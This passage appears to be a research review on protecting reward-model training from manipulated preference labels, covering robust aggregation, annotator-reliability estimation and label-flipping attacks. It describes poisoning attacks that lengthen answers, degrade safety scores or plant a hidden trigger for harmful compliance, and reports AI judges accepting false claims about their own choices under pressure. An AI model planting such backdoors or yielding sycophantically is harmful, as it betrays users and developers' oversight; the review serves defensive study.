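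The same limit applies to honest raters. If three people honestly give an item 10 and L = 1, its score is only 3. If a fourth person then gives it −100, the score falls to 2, while the ordinary median would stay at 10. When honest raters clearly agree and outnumber the liars, the ordinary median is the better choice.

The formula becomes very simple for preference labels. Count a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as −1, so that zero means no preference. If k of n votes favour A, the regularised median is

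$$L \times (2k - n)$$

cut off at 1 and −1. This is A's lead in votes multiplied by L. With L = 0.1 it gives:

| Votes, A–B | Plain average | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 5–0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7–3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60–40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

This setting gives a single vote little influence, so it protects items with only one label, which trimming does not. With exactly ten votes, it returns the plain average. With many more votes, it exaggerates narrow leads, as trimming does, and turns a 60–40 split into a unanimous result. To preserve margins, a developer would have to treat items with many labels differently.

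#### What the protection costs

The full method of Allouah and colleagues, called Mehestan, also puts raters on a common scale, since some people are harsher than others. It then combines their scores with the regularised median. They prove that Mehestan is L-Lipschitz resilient. They also prove that if all raters share the same underlying preferences and every pair of raters has items in common that allow a comparison, Mehestan recovers those preferences once each item has more than N₀ raters, where

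$$N_0 = \frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest difference between true scores}}{\text{smallest non-zero difference}}\right)^2$$

Halving each rater's influence doubles the number of raters the guarantee requires. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, the ratio is 4, and the guarantee requires 1,280 raters per item when L = 0.1. No preference dataset described above has close to that many. The number is sufficient rather than necessary, and Allouah and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid the trade-off.

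Their experiments suggest that the method needs far fewer raters in practice. They simulated 150 voters and 300 items. In the tests with malicious voters, each honest voter scored only about 8% of the items, while each malicious voter scored all of them. Setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest, and made the method much more tolerant of malicious voters than having no limit. But at the lowest densities, a simpler median of rescaled scores did better. The malicious voters all submitted the same random scores, so the tests didn't include an attack designed to exploit the rule.

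Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can always recover preferences shared by a majority of sufficiently active voters. If they are right, a developer can't both limit every rater's influence and guarantee that an honest majority will prevail.

Tournesol, a platform where contributors score videos, already uses this kind of limit. *Solidago* (2022), which describes the platform's scoring system, sets L at 0.1 and the minimum score for a recommendation at 20. Two contributors can raise a video's score to at most 19.6, so a recommendation requires at least three. With L = 0.05, the same formula would require five. The limit also prevents two honest fans from getting an obscure video recommended, and it doesn't stop three people who coordinate.

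### Limiting the influence of a comparison

Reward models learn from comparisons between answers, not from separate scores for each item. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) prove a related guarantee for a generalised Bradley–Terry model that learns from comparisons and ratings together. The model starts from a prior, an assumption made before seeing any data, that rewards are close to zero. They show that adding, removing or altering labels can change the fitted scores by at most a constant times the number of labels affected. A stronger prior makes the constant smaller.

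A simple case shows how the prior works. Without one, a single vote for A pushes the fitted reward gap towards infinity. Now suppose the prior for the gap is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best gap g after one vote satisfies

$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{g}}$$

which gives about 0.40. The prior also shrinks honest results: the gap for seven votes out of ten falls from 0.85 to about 0.58. Fageot and colleagues acknowledge this cost: a strong prior improves resilience but fits the data less well.

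Their limit applies to each label, whereas *Robust Sparse Voting* limits each person's influence. With a limit only on labels, an annotator who supplies a thousand could have up to a thousand times the influence of someone who supplies one. Capping the number of labels per person would also limit each annotator's total influence, which gives developers another reason to spread the work among more annotators.

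Neither kind of limit stops an annotator from pushing many items slightly in the same direction. A rater who scores every video can move every score by L. An annotator who always votes for the longer answer affects each item only slightly, but a reward model can still learn the pattern. The proof by Fageot and colleagues covers models that score each answer with a linear function of fixed features. It doesn't extend to a neural network that learns its own features, so the effect of manipulated labels on such a reward model has to be measured.

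## How much do manipulated labels change a reward model?

A reward model also pools labels, because it learns which features of an answer people prefer instead of keeping a separate result for each item. A developer with only one label per item therefore still gets some of the protection that several would give. The amount of protection depends on whether the bad labels have anything in common.

### Scattered errors and patterned errors

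Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 pairs of answers, each with one concise answer, one long answer and one label. If 80% of the labels favour the concise answer, the reward model learns a reward gap of 1.39 between the two. Flipping 500 labels (0.5%) at random lowers the concise answers' share to 79.7% and the gap to 1.37.

Now suppose that 1,000 of the items are medical questions, and that all 500 flips turn votes for a concise medical answer into votes for a long one. The concise share on medical questions falls from 80% to 30%. If the reward model can distinguish medical questions from the others, it learns a gap of −0.85 on them and keeps a gap of about 1.39 on the rest. It then scores long medical answers above concise ones, whereas scattered errors barely change the gap because they are averaged over all the items.

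Flipping a random fraction ε of all labels changes a vote share p to p′, where on average

$$p' - \frac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random flips therefore move every share towards an even split, but the leading answer stays ahead as long as the flips affect fewer than half the labels. They also add random variation, which averages out with more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this with 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of which had the wrong label. The reward models still followed the scaling trend seen with perfect labels, though a little less closely. The paper's theory implies that noisy labels require more comparisons.

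More data doesn't remove an error that many annotators share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions might shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction. If such a shift moved an answer's share from 50% to 53%, the fitted reward gap would move by 0.12 however many labels the developer collected. Training the AI system can then enlarge the effect. Developers usually penalise the system for straying from its starting point. With a penalty of strength λ, optimal training would multiply the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), which is 3.3 for λ = 0.1. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured such a shift in preference labels.

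In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) directly compared the effects of random and patterned label errors. They trained small reward models on about 102,000 comparisons related to safety, with some labels flipped either at random or in a pattern aimed at safety, and tested the models on RewardBench. The table gives the scores of the smaller model, which has one billion parameters.

| Labels flipped | Safety, scattered | Safety, patterned | Chat, scattered | Chat, patterned |
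|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 91.3 |

About 500 patterned flips lowered the safety score by nine points, while ten times as many scattered flips had no clear effect on safety. With 5% of labels flipped, scattered flips lowered the chat score but patterned flips did not, so a developer who watched only the chat score would have missed the attack. In a model three times as large, the safety score fell eight points with 0.5% patterned flips and almost 20 points with 5%.

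A trained model's scores can change even when every label is honest. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, changed them just by choosing which people judged which items, without changing anyone's workload.

### Smaller margins, similar accuracy

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, studied scattered errors over a wider range. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, then trained reward models based on DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion) on the resulting data. Wu repeated each run with several random seeds and tested the models on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels.

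The damage looked very different on two measures. The reward margin is the average amount by which a model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one. According to curves Wu fitted to the results, the smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%. By the formula above, a model that fitted the labels exactly would lose at least half of every gap once 25% of labels were wrong, so the larger model's resistance must come partly from how it trains. Wu cautions that production reward models, which are larger still, may behave differently.

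Accuracy is the fraction of comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. It changed much less, as the smaller model's results show:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Test pairs on which the model reversed its preference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the margin, so it stays the same when a margin shrinks without changing sign. It also reflects only the net effect of reversals. With 10% of labels swapped, the model reversed its ranking on about one test pair in nine, but nearly as many of these reversals went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Two models trained on clean labels with different seeds would probably disagree on some pairs too, so the swapped labels may not account for every reversal.

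Narrow damage is even harder to see in an overall figure. In the medical example, a model that ranks 1% of the items the wrong way round still agrees with 79.4% of honest labels, down from 80%. Wu's test labels were not manipulated, but developers usually hold back some of the same annotators' work for testing. Those labels contain the same pattern, so learning it would raise the model's measured accuracy to 79.9% in the medical example.

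Swapping labels also made the reward model favor longer answers more strongly. As the share of swapped labels rose from zero to 30%, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.29. At 50%, the labels contained no information about quality, but the model still tended to rank longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The test used 200 prompts with up to 64 answers each, and a clean reward model scored every pick. Selection by a clean model raised that score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased, and with 50% of labels swapped, selection was effectively no better than a random pick.

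Meanwhile, the top score from every corrupted model kept rising as N grew. This was bound to happen, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two, whatever the scores measure. Rising rewards are therefore no evidence that a reward model works. The judge in this test was a reward model trained on HH-RLHF's noisy labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse people would have found the answers.

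Wu found that one statistical test detected this kind of corruption even at the 10% level. But the test compares several trained models and requires a clean reference, which a developer who doubts the labels doesn't have.

### Close pairs

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively. Swapping the pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact in both kinds of model, while swapping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. The smaller model reversed its preference on 23% of test pairs after the large-margin swaps and on 40% after the small-margin swaps, close to the 44% it reached when half of all labels were swapped at random.

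This is surprising, because when the Bradley–Terry model fits a single item on its own, a vote against a near-unanimous group moves the gap further than a vote on an evenly split item. Wu suggests that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs, but the experiment doesn't test this. The finding comes from one dataset and two fairly small models, and it concerns general damage. An attacker with a narrow aim, like the one in *SAFER*, may have more effect by manipulating other labels.

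Rankings of whole AI systems are also fragile when the top scores are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two systems' answers and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in 100,000, was enough to change which system came first. The removed votes were selected for their effect on the ranking, and the leading systems had nearly equal scores.

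Ordinary mistakes are also more common on close pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement and reward models tend to memorise the resulting errors.

Another of Wu's experiments suggests that many annotators hold only weak preferences about such answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF and explained some of their choices. In four cases per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants did not point out the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never noticed one.

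In about a third of the cases, the explanation still fitted the answer the participant had really chosen. In about a fifth, it fitted the substitute, and one participant called an answer "specific and accurate" even though it described Lucifer as a planet. Most of the other explanations were too vague to match to either answer. The page showed one answer without its letter, so participants had little to remind them of their choice, and Wu didn't ask them to choose again. It therefore doesn't follow from the study that 91% of labels are arbitrary.

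The experiment does show that asking annotators to justify a label is a poor way to catch errors. The participants also agreed with HH-RLHF's labels on only 56.1% of pairs, when chance alone would give about 50%. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency leans in particular directions, so a reward model can't simply average out the errors from weak preferences, as it could if they were purely random.

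Replacing people with AI judges may not solve the problem. Wu told fifteen language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, that they had chosen the answer they had just rejected. Nine almost always corrected the false statement, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%, when the conversation contained only its choice and not its reasoning. Open pressure was much more effective than the false statement, and the models changed their choice in a median of 91.4% of cases when told that the other answer was much better.

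### How few changes are enough?

An attack on preference labels can leave the usual measures almost unchanged. In the 2023 paper *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Wang, Wu and colleagues altered labels to make a language model write longer answers. The model wrote longer answers on 73% of test prompts, compared with 57% after random changes, while the reward model's accuracy on safety fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%.

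In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) pursued the same aim while trying to change as few labels as possible. They changed 5% of HH-RLHF's labels and trained three models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The models' answers became 55%, 108% and 163% longer on average. With only 3.5 to 4% of labels changed, they were still 27%, 87% and 127% longer.

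The possible reduction was smaller on a dataset about half the size, and there was none on a dataset of 3,820 items. Collecting more labels therefore doesn't necessarily raise the fraction an attacker must control. But this attacker could see the whole dataset and change any label, and the theory also assumes detailed knowledge of the model.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that plant a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The attackers could add the phrase to prompts, so they had more power than the annotators considered here. Corrupting 2% of the comparisons made the trigger work every time in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, but corrupting even 5% had almost no effect when training used a separate reward model.

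The attacks were more effective when the attacker had also corrupted examples in the earlier stage, where the model learns to follow instructions. With DPO, corrupting 0.5% of that stage's refusal examples and 1% of the comparisons was nearly always enough for the attack to succeed. The attack through a reward model, which had failed without this earlier corruption, also succeeded. A developer who tests each stage separately could miss this risk.

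*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* reports the smallest absolute number of flipped labels. Seven flips redirected a simple DPO model almost exactly to the attacker's target, but the dataset had only 50 comparisons, so seven was 14% of it. The attacker also knew all the features the model used, and the researchers picked a target they knew seven flips could reach.

The same paper proves that some targets are out of reach for a small budget. Write g for the gradient of the honest training loss at the attacker's target, which is zero if the honest labels would lead there anyway. Each flip can cancel only a limited part of g, so reaching the target exactly requires

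$$\text{number of flips} \ge \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}$$

where β is a constant that the developer sets for training. The further the attacker wants to move the model, the larger g tends to be. It also adds up contributions from every honest label, so it usually grows with the dataset. The proof covers models that score answers with fixed features, not neural networks that learn their own.

Systems that learn from their users' votes can be easier to influence. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one ordinary user could cause lasting changes in a model's output for everybody, such as false financial news or less secure code. That user also wrote the prompts, which an annotator with assigned items can't do.

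### How many annotators is that?

The table shows how many annotators these fractions represent if everyone labels the same number of items, rounded up to whole people. The workforce sizes are roughly those reported for four projects.

| Workforce | 1% of labels | 5% of labels | 16% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (InstructGPT) | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 115 (HH-RLHF) | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1,000 (HelpSteer2) | 10 | 50 | 160 |
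| 6,400 (HelpSteer3-Preference) | 64 | 320 | 1,024 |

When workloads are uneven, a much smaller number of annotators can supply the same share of the labels. At one stage, about 20 crowdworkers supplied most of the HH-RLHF data, averaging 4% each, so four of them would have supplied about 16%.

The table is too pessimistic in other ways. A group that supplies 5% of the labels changes fewer than 5%, because some of its votes match what an honest annotator would have chosen. If honest votes split evenly between long and short answers, half of the group's votes for the long answer change nothing, so the group must supply 10% of the labels to change 5%.

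Random assignment limits the group further. The attackers in *SAFER* could choose which labels to flip, and flipping 0.5% was enough to do serious damage. An annotator randomly assigned 0.5% of the dataset would receive only two or three of the 500 items the attackers chose. The published percentages therefore apply to an attacker who can edit the dataset, and a group of annotators would usually have to supply a larger share of the labels to have the same effect.

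Such a group can still push one preference everywhere. Suppose it supplies a fraction s of the labels and always votes for the long answer, while a fraction p of honest annotators prefer the concise one. The concise share becomes (1 − s)p, and the reward model learns to prefer long answers if

$$p < \frac{1}{2(1-s)}$$

If the group controls 1% of the labels, it can reverse an honest majority only when that majority is below 50.5%. This threshold rises to 52.6% with 5% of the labels and 59.5% with 16%. If 80% of honest annotators prefer the concise answer, a group with 16% of the labels can't reverse the preference, but it cuts the reward gap from 1.39 to 0.72.

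Manipulated annotators are most likely to reverse a preference when honest annotators are almost evenly split. In Wu's experiment, wrong labels on these close pairs also did the most damage overall. Trimming each pair's labels protects close pairs the least, because a manipulated vote on them looks the same as an honest one.

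## Can the consensus filter find bad annotators instead of bad labels?

A developer can't tell from one vote for B whether the annotator was lying or preferred B, but can learn more from a thousand votes by the same annotator, because other people have voted on some of the same items. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) uses these overlaps to apply the consensus filter to annotators instead of labels. The method estimates how reliable each annotator is, discarding extreme evidence along the way, and then gives reliable annotators more weight.

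### Estimating skill without an answer key

The method starts from a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 to estimate observers' error rates. In its simplest version, the one-coin model, every item has one correct answer, and annotator i gives it with the same probability p_i on every item, independently of the other annotators.

For items with two possible answers, define the annotator's skill as s_i = 2p_i − 1. This is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

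$$P(\text{agree}) = p_ip_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j) = \frac{1+s_is_j}{2}$$

Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 therefore gives the product of the two skills.

Suppose three annotators are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, which makes their skills 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The first and second agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. The developer sees only these agreement rates and converts them to 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 0.64, and the square root of that is the first annotator's skill, 0.8, which the developer has found without knowing any correct answers.

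With more annotators, the converted rates fill a matrix with one row and one column per person. Each entry is the product of two annotators' skills, so the matrix has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of every other row. Some entries are missing because some pairs of annotators have no items in common. A manipulated annotator, who doesn't follow the one-coin model, can corrupt their whole row and column but leaves the rest of the matrix intact.

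Once the developer knows the annotators' skills, the best way to combine votes under this model is to weight each vote by ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)). The three annotators above get weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41, so the first outvotes the other two together. An annotator who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

However, the matrix doesn't determine the signs of the skills. Skills of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.2 would produce the same agreement rates as 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, so the developer has to assume whether the crowd is mostly right or mostly wrong.

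### Turning labels into a consensus problem

Ma and Olshevsky's filter, Matrix-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (M-MSR), works on any matrix of positive numbers whose honest entries have the form X_ij = a_i b_j. For annotators, Ma and Olshevsky apply it to the absolute values of the entries and work out the signs of the skills afterwards.

M-MSR keeps a guess u_i for each row and a guess v_j for each column. If v_j were exactly right, dividing X_ij by it would give a_i. Each round therefore has two steps:

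1. For every row, divide each known entry by the guess for its column. Discard up to F results above the row's current guess and up to F below it, starting with the most extreme, and average the rest. This is the new u_i.
2. Do the same for every column, using the new row guesses.

The filter is nearly the same as in W-MSR, but it isn't obvious why consensus theory should apply, since labels are not a shared state that people revise until they agree. The algorithm creates such a state itself. Write each guess as the true value with an error in scale:

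$$u_i = a_i k_i, \qquad v_j = \frac{b_j}{k'_j}$$

For an honest entry, dividing by the column's guess v_j gives X_ij / v_j = a_i k'_j. Step 1 therefore sets the row's scale factor k_i to an average of the columns' factors k'_j, and step 2 averages in the other direction, using reciprocals. The scale factors behave like agents' values in a consensus network, where two annotators are neighbours if they have labelled enough items in common. Once all the factors equal a common value k, each product u_i v_j is a_i k × b_j / k = a_i b_j, and the algorithm has recovered the honest part of the matrix.

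If an annotator has skill 0.8 and their honest neighbours have skills of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the honest entries in the annotator's row are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.32. A manipulated annotator adds a misleading entry of 0.08. If every column guess is currently 0.5, dividing the entries by that guess gives 0.96, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.16. With F = 1 and a current row guess of 0.7, the filter discards 0.96 and 0.16, and the new row guess is 0.72. The honest columns have scale factors of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, and the row's scale factor has moved from 0.875 to 0.9, which is inside their range.

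This use of consensus avoids a weakness of the original. In a sensor network, a manipulated sensor can determine which value in the honest range the others agree on. Here a manipulated annotator may be able to influence the final k, but k cancels out of every product, so its value doesn't matter as long as the factors converge to the same value.

### How many manipulated annotators can it tolerate?

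The guarantee for M-MSR depends on a graph that has one point for each row and one for each column, and links a row to a column if the developer knows their agreement rate. Under the F-local limit from consensus theory, no row or column has more than F corrupted neighbours. Ma and Olshevsky prove that, under this limit, M-MSR recovers all the honest rows and columns if and only if the graph is (2F+1)-robust. This condition depends on which annotators label the same items, so several labels per item help only if they link enough different annotators.

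They also analyse random graphs with n rows, n columns and a probability p for each link. As n grows, M-MSR succeeds with a probability that approaches 1 if

$$p \ge \frac{\ln n + 2F\ln\ln n + x}{n}$$

where x grows without limit but more slowly than ln ln n. If the density is just below this threshold, with −x in place of x, there will almost certainly be an attack that defeats every method of a broad class. The class contains all methods that never spread the scale factors further apart than they were at the start, which is a sensible thing to require. On random graphs, M-MSR is therefore close to the best possible.

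The result is less encouraging for a fixed fraction β of manipulated annotators. Each row has about pn neighbours, of whom about βpn are manipulated, so F has to be at least that large. Substituting this into the condition gives

$$pn\,(1-2\beta\ln\ln n) \ge \ln n + x$$

No density satisfies this once 2β ln ln n reaches 1. Since ln ln n has no upper limit, every fixed fraction β eventually becomes too large as n grows. But ln ln n grows extremely slowly. Ma and Olshevsky calculate that with ten billion annotators, more than the world's population, the limit on β, 1/(2 ln ln n), is still about 16%.

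That figure isn't a guarantee for a pool of 100. The theorem applies as n approaches infinity and doesn't give the probability of success at any particular size. The lemmas behind it also hold F constant, while F in the 16% calculation grows with the pool. For n = 100 the same expression gives 33%, which is more than the exact condition allows. Even if all 100 annotators share items with one another, the rows and columns can be divided into two groups so that no row or column has more than 49 neighbours outside its own group. The graph is then at most 49-robust, so F can't exceed 24.

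Real preference data has far less overlap than that. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons with four labels each, so six pairs of annotators share each comparison. Its 227 annotators form 25,651 possible pairs, which share about 2.4 items each on average. An agreement rate based on two or three items mostly reflects chance, and the theorem assumes exact rates. HH-RLHF has one label per comparison, so its annotators share no items and the matrix is empty.

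### Tests with added adversaries

Ma and Olshevsky tested the method on 17 public datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether a photograph shows a duck or whether one sentence follows from another. They turned some annotators into adversaries, increasing the number from none to about half the crowd. The adversaries all gave the same answers, 90% of which were wrong, and each labelled about half the items. In one dataset of 3,742 images, ordinary annotators had labelled 56 each on average, so one adversary supplied as many labels as about 33 of them.

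With adversaries among the annotators, M-MSR performed best on 16 of the 17 datasets, against twelve other methods that included a plain majority vote. The exception was a set of headlines judged for surprise, where the ordinary annotators were wrong 51% of the time, so there was no reliable majority to learn from. On five datasets that Ma and Olshevsky class as large, M-MSR was the only method that still worked when nearly half the annotators were adversaries. Without adversaries, other methods did better on some of the datasets.

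On the large datasets, M-MSR's error stayed near 10% because it gave these adversaries negative skill and reversed their votes, which turned answers that were 90% wrong into answers that were 90% right. Adversaries who mix true and false answers are harder to exploit this way. In simulations with 80 annotators, 20 of them adversaries, the error rose from zero to about 35% as the adversaries' accuracy increased from zero to one half.

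In the simulations, M-MSR was most useful when adversaries labelled far more items than ordinary annotators. When each adversary labelled about 40% of the items and each ordinary annotator about 4%, the other methods were wrong more than 60% of the time and M-MSR usually less than 20%. When adversaries labelled about as many items as everyone else, nearly all the methods had error rates below 50%. Capping how many items each person labels would therefore prevent much of the damage that M-MSR repairs.

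### When the minority is honest

The duck is either in the photograph or not. Many preference items have no such answer, and the one-coin model then misreads honest disagreement.

Suppose 70% of annotators like concise answers and 30% like detailed ones, and everyone votes according to their own taste 90% of the time. Two people with the same taste agree on 82% of items, which converts to 0.64, while two people with different tastes agree on 18%, which converts to −0.64. Skills of 0.8 for the majority and −0.8 for the minority reproduce these numbers exactly. The minority looks like saboteurs who are wrong 90% of the time, and because the model fits perfectly, checking its fit would not reveal the mistake.

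The weighted vote then counts the minority's votes in reverse, which turns honest dissent into support for the majority, whereas trimming deletes it. If the developer corrected the training labels in the same way, the share of labels favoring concise answers would rise from 66% to 90%, and the fitted reward gap would rise from 0.66 to 2.20.

Tastes rarely differ on everything, so suppose that half the items concern length and half concern factual accuracy, where all annotators choose the better answer 90% of the time. Members of different groups now agree on half of all items, which converts to zero. The best fit with one skill per person gives members of the majority a skill of 0.8 and members of the minority a skill of zero. People who like detailed answers would lose their influence on factual accuracy too, although they judge it as well as anyone.

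More flexible models don't remove this problem. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, use the full Dawid–Skene model, in which each annotator has a separate error rate for every combination of true and reported answer. Honest annotators' agreement rates still follow a simple pattern, which the method uses to sort annotators into two groups. It can identify the honest group only if the developer already trusts one annotator or assumes that most annotators are honest. If the two groups differ in taste, the trusted annotator's taste could determine which group the method classifies as adversarial.

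### Learning trust together with the reward

M-MSR needs annotators to share items, but a reward model can connect people who have none in common. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, train a reward model and one trust weight per annotator at the same time, in a method called TriTrust-PBRL. They add the weight α_k of annotator k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

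$$P(k \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If response A's reward is 1.39 higher than B's, an annotator with weight 1 chooses A 80% of the time, one with weight 0 chooses at random, and one with weight −1 chooses A 20% of the time. Training raises an annotator's weight when their labels match the current rewards and lowers it when they contradict them. A negative weight makes the reward model learn the opposite of that annotator's labels.

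Hosseini and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, with four simulated experts who labelled separate sets of comparisons. When one expert reversed every preference, its weight turned negative early in training. On two tasks, opening a door and sweeping an object into a target area, the robot did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. A standard method that weighted all experts equally failed or did much worse. When that one expert answered at random instead, its weight stayed near zero, and the method's advantage over an existing filter for individual labels was small.

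A reliable majority was again essential. In a walking task with five experts, performance stayed poor when adversaries dominated, even with more comparisons. Some mixed groups did well with 5,000 comparisons and worse with 10,000, possibly because early mistakes in the reward model affected which data the robot collected next. The sign problem also applies here. Reversing all the rewards and all the weights leaves every probability unchanged, so the labels alone can't determine which version is right.

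Hosseini and colleagues say that diverse preferences are rarely a concern in robotics, where the goal is fairly standard, but arise naturally with language models. No simulated expert had a legitimate reason to disagree. With the two tastes described above, the method would tend to give honest people negative weights.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies reliability estimates to real preference data. Its method, RGPO, uses the full Dawid–Skene model with three possible labels (A, B or a tie). It alternates between estimating the true preference on each item and estimating each annotator's error rates until the two sets of estimates are consistent. It then drops the items it considers ties and gives more weight to the remaining items on which reliable annotators agree more strongly.

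Like every Dawid–Skene method, RGPO assumes that each comparison has a true preference. Huang, Zong and colleagues describe this preference as a statistical summary of conflicting opinions, not an objectively correct answer. But the calculation still counts disagreement with the summary as error and lowers the scores of annotators who disagree.

The reliability scores on MultiPref averaged 0.646, and most fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Most annotators who scored below 0.4 had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. A developer who dismissed everyone below 0.4 would mostly lose people who had labelled few items, whether or not they had labelled them well.

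RGPO also discards many more comparisons than simple pooling does. The share treated as ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. The results below show how often an automatic judge preferred answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on MultiPref with DPO, to those of a fixed GPT-4 model.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
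| Simple pooling | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Simple pooling, without the items on which annotators felt least confident | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO's agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO's reliability estimates only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The reliability estimates account for most of the gain, but that doesn't prove that finding unreliable people helped. On Arena-Hard, leaving out low-confidence items worked almost as well as the estimates did. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so RGPO treated the first label listed for every item as one person's, the second as another's, and so on. Most scores still improved. Much of the benefit may therefore come from dropping doubtful items. Huang, Zong and colleagues added no manipulated annotators, and a higher win rate doesn't measure whether the model serves people with minority tastes.

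### What happens when developers filter people

Ghafouri and colleagues studied how filtering annotators changes the pooled verdict, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings to get an inconsistency ratio. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied about as much within the theme as in a random set.

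The more consistent half of the annotators, those with lower ratios, rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Filtering by consistency therefore also selects for strictness. The reported change in 18.6% of majority verdicts comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some of these changes may just reflect close votes.

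The ratio is also an imperfect measure of reliability. *PluriHarms* (2026) reports that its prompts span the whole range of harm, so one theme can include both mild and severe requests. An annotator who carefully separates them will have widely spread ratings and may look less consistent than one who rates everything in the theme at 90. *PluriHarms* also reports systematic disagreement about harm and describes the limits of alignment that relies only on consensus. So the stricter verdicts may be better, or they may just come from people with stricter values.

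Ghafouri and colleagues also did not find a separate group of bad annotators to remove. The ratios varied smoothly across people, so any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation.

### Telling manipulation from dissent

A developer can't use agreement rates to distinguish annotators who sabotage labels from those who sincerely disagree, because both groups disagree with the majority in the same way. To tell them apart, the developer needs information from outside the pool of labels.

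Items with known answers are the simplest source of evidence about annotators. If one response answers the question and the other is about something else, taste hardly matters, so a dissenter will still choose correctly, while someone who guesses or reverses every label often won't. Community Alignment's attention tests worked this way, but such tests don't measure how someone behaves on contested items.

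Repeated items show whether a person has a stable opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator in the PRISM dataset who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their own choice in 68% of comparisons, and someone with that true rate could easily score anywhere from 50% to 85% on 20 repeats.

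Repeats also can't expose a manipulated annotator who follows a fixed rule, such as always preferring the longer answer. That annotator may be more consistent than any honest one. Suppose 10 of 100 annotators follow such a rule and the developer removes the less consistent half. If all 50 removed are honest, the manipulated share doubles from 10% to 20%.

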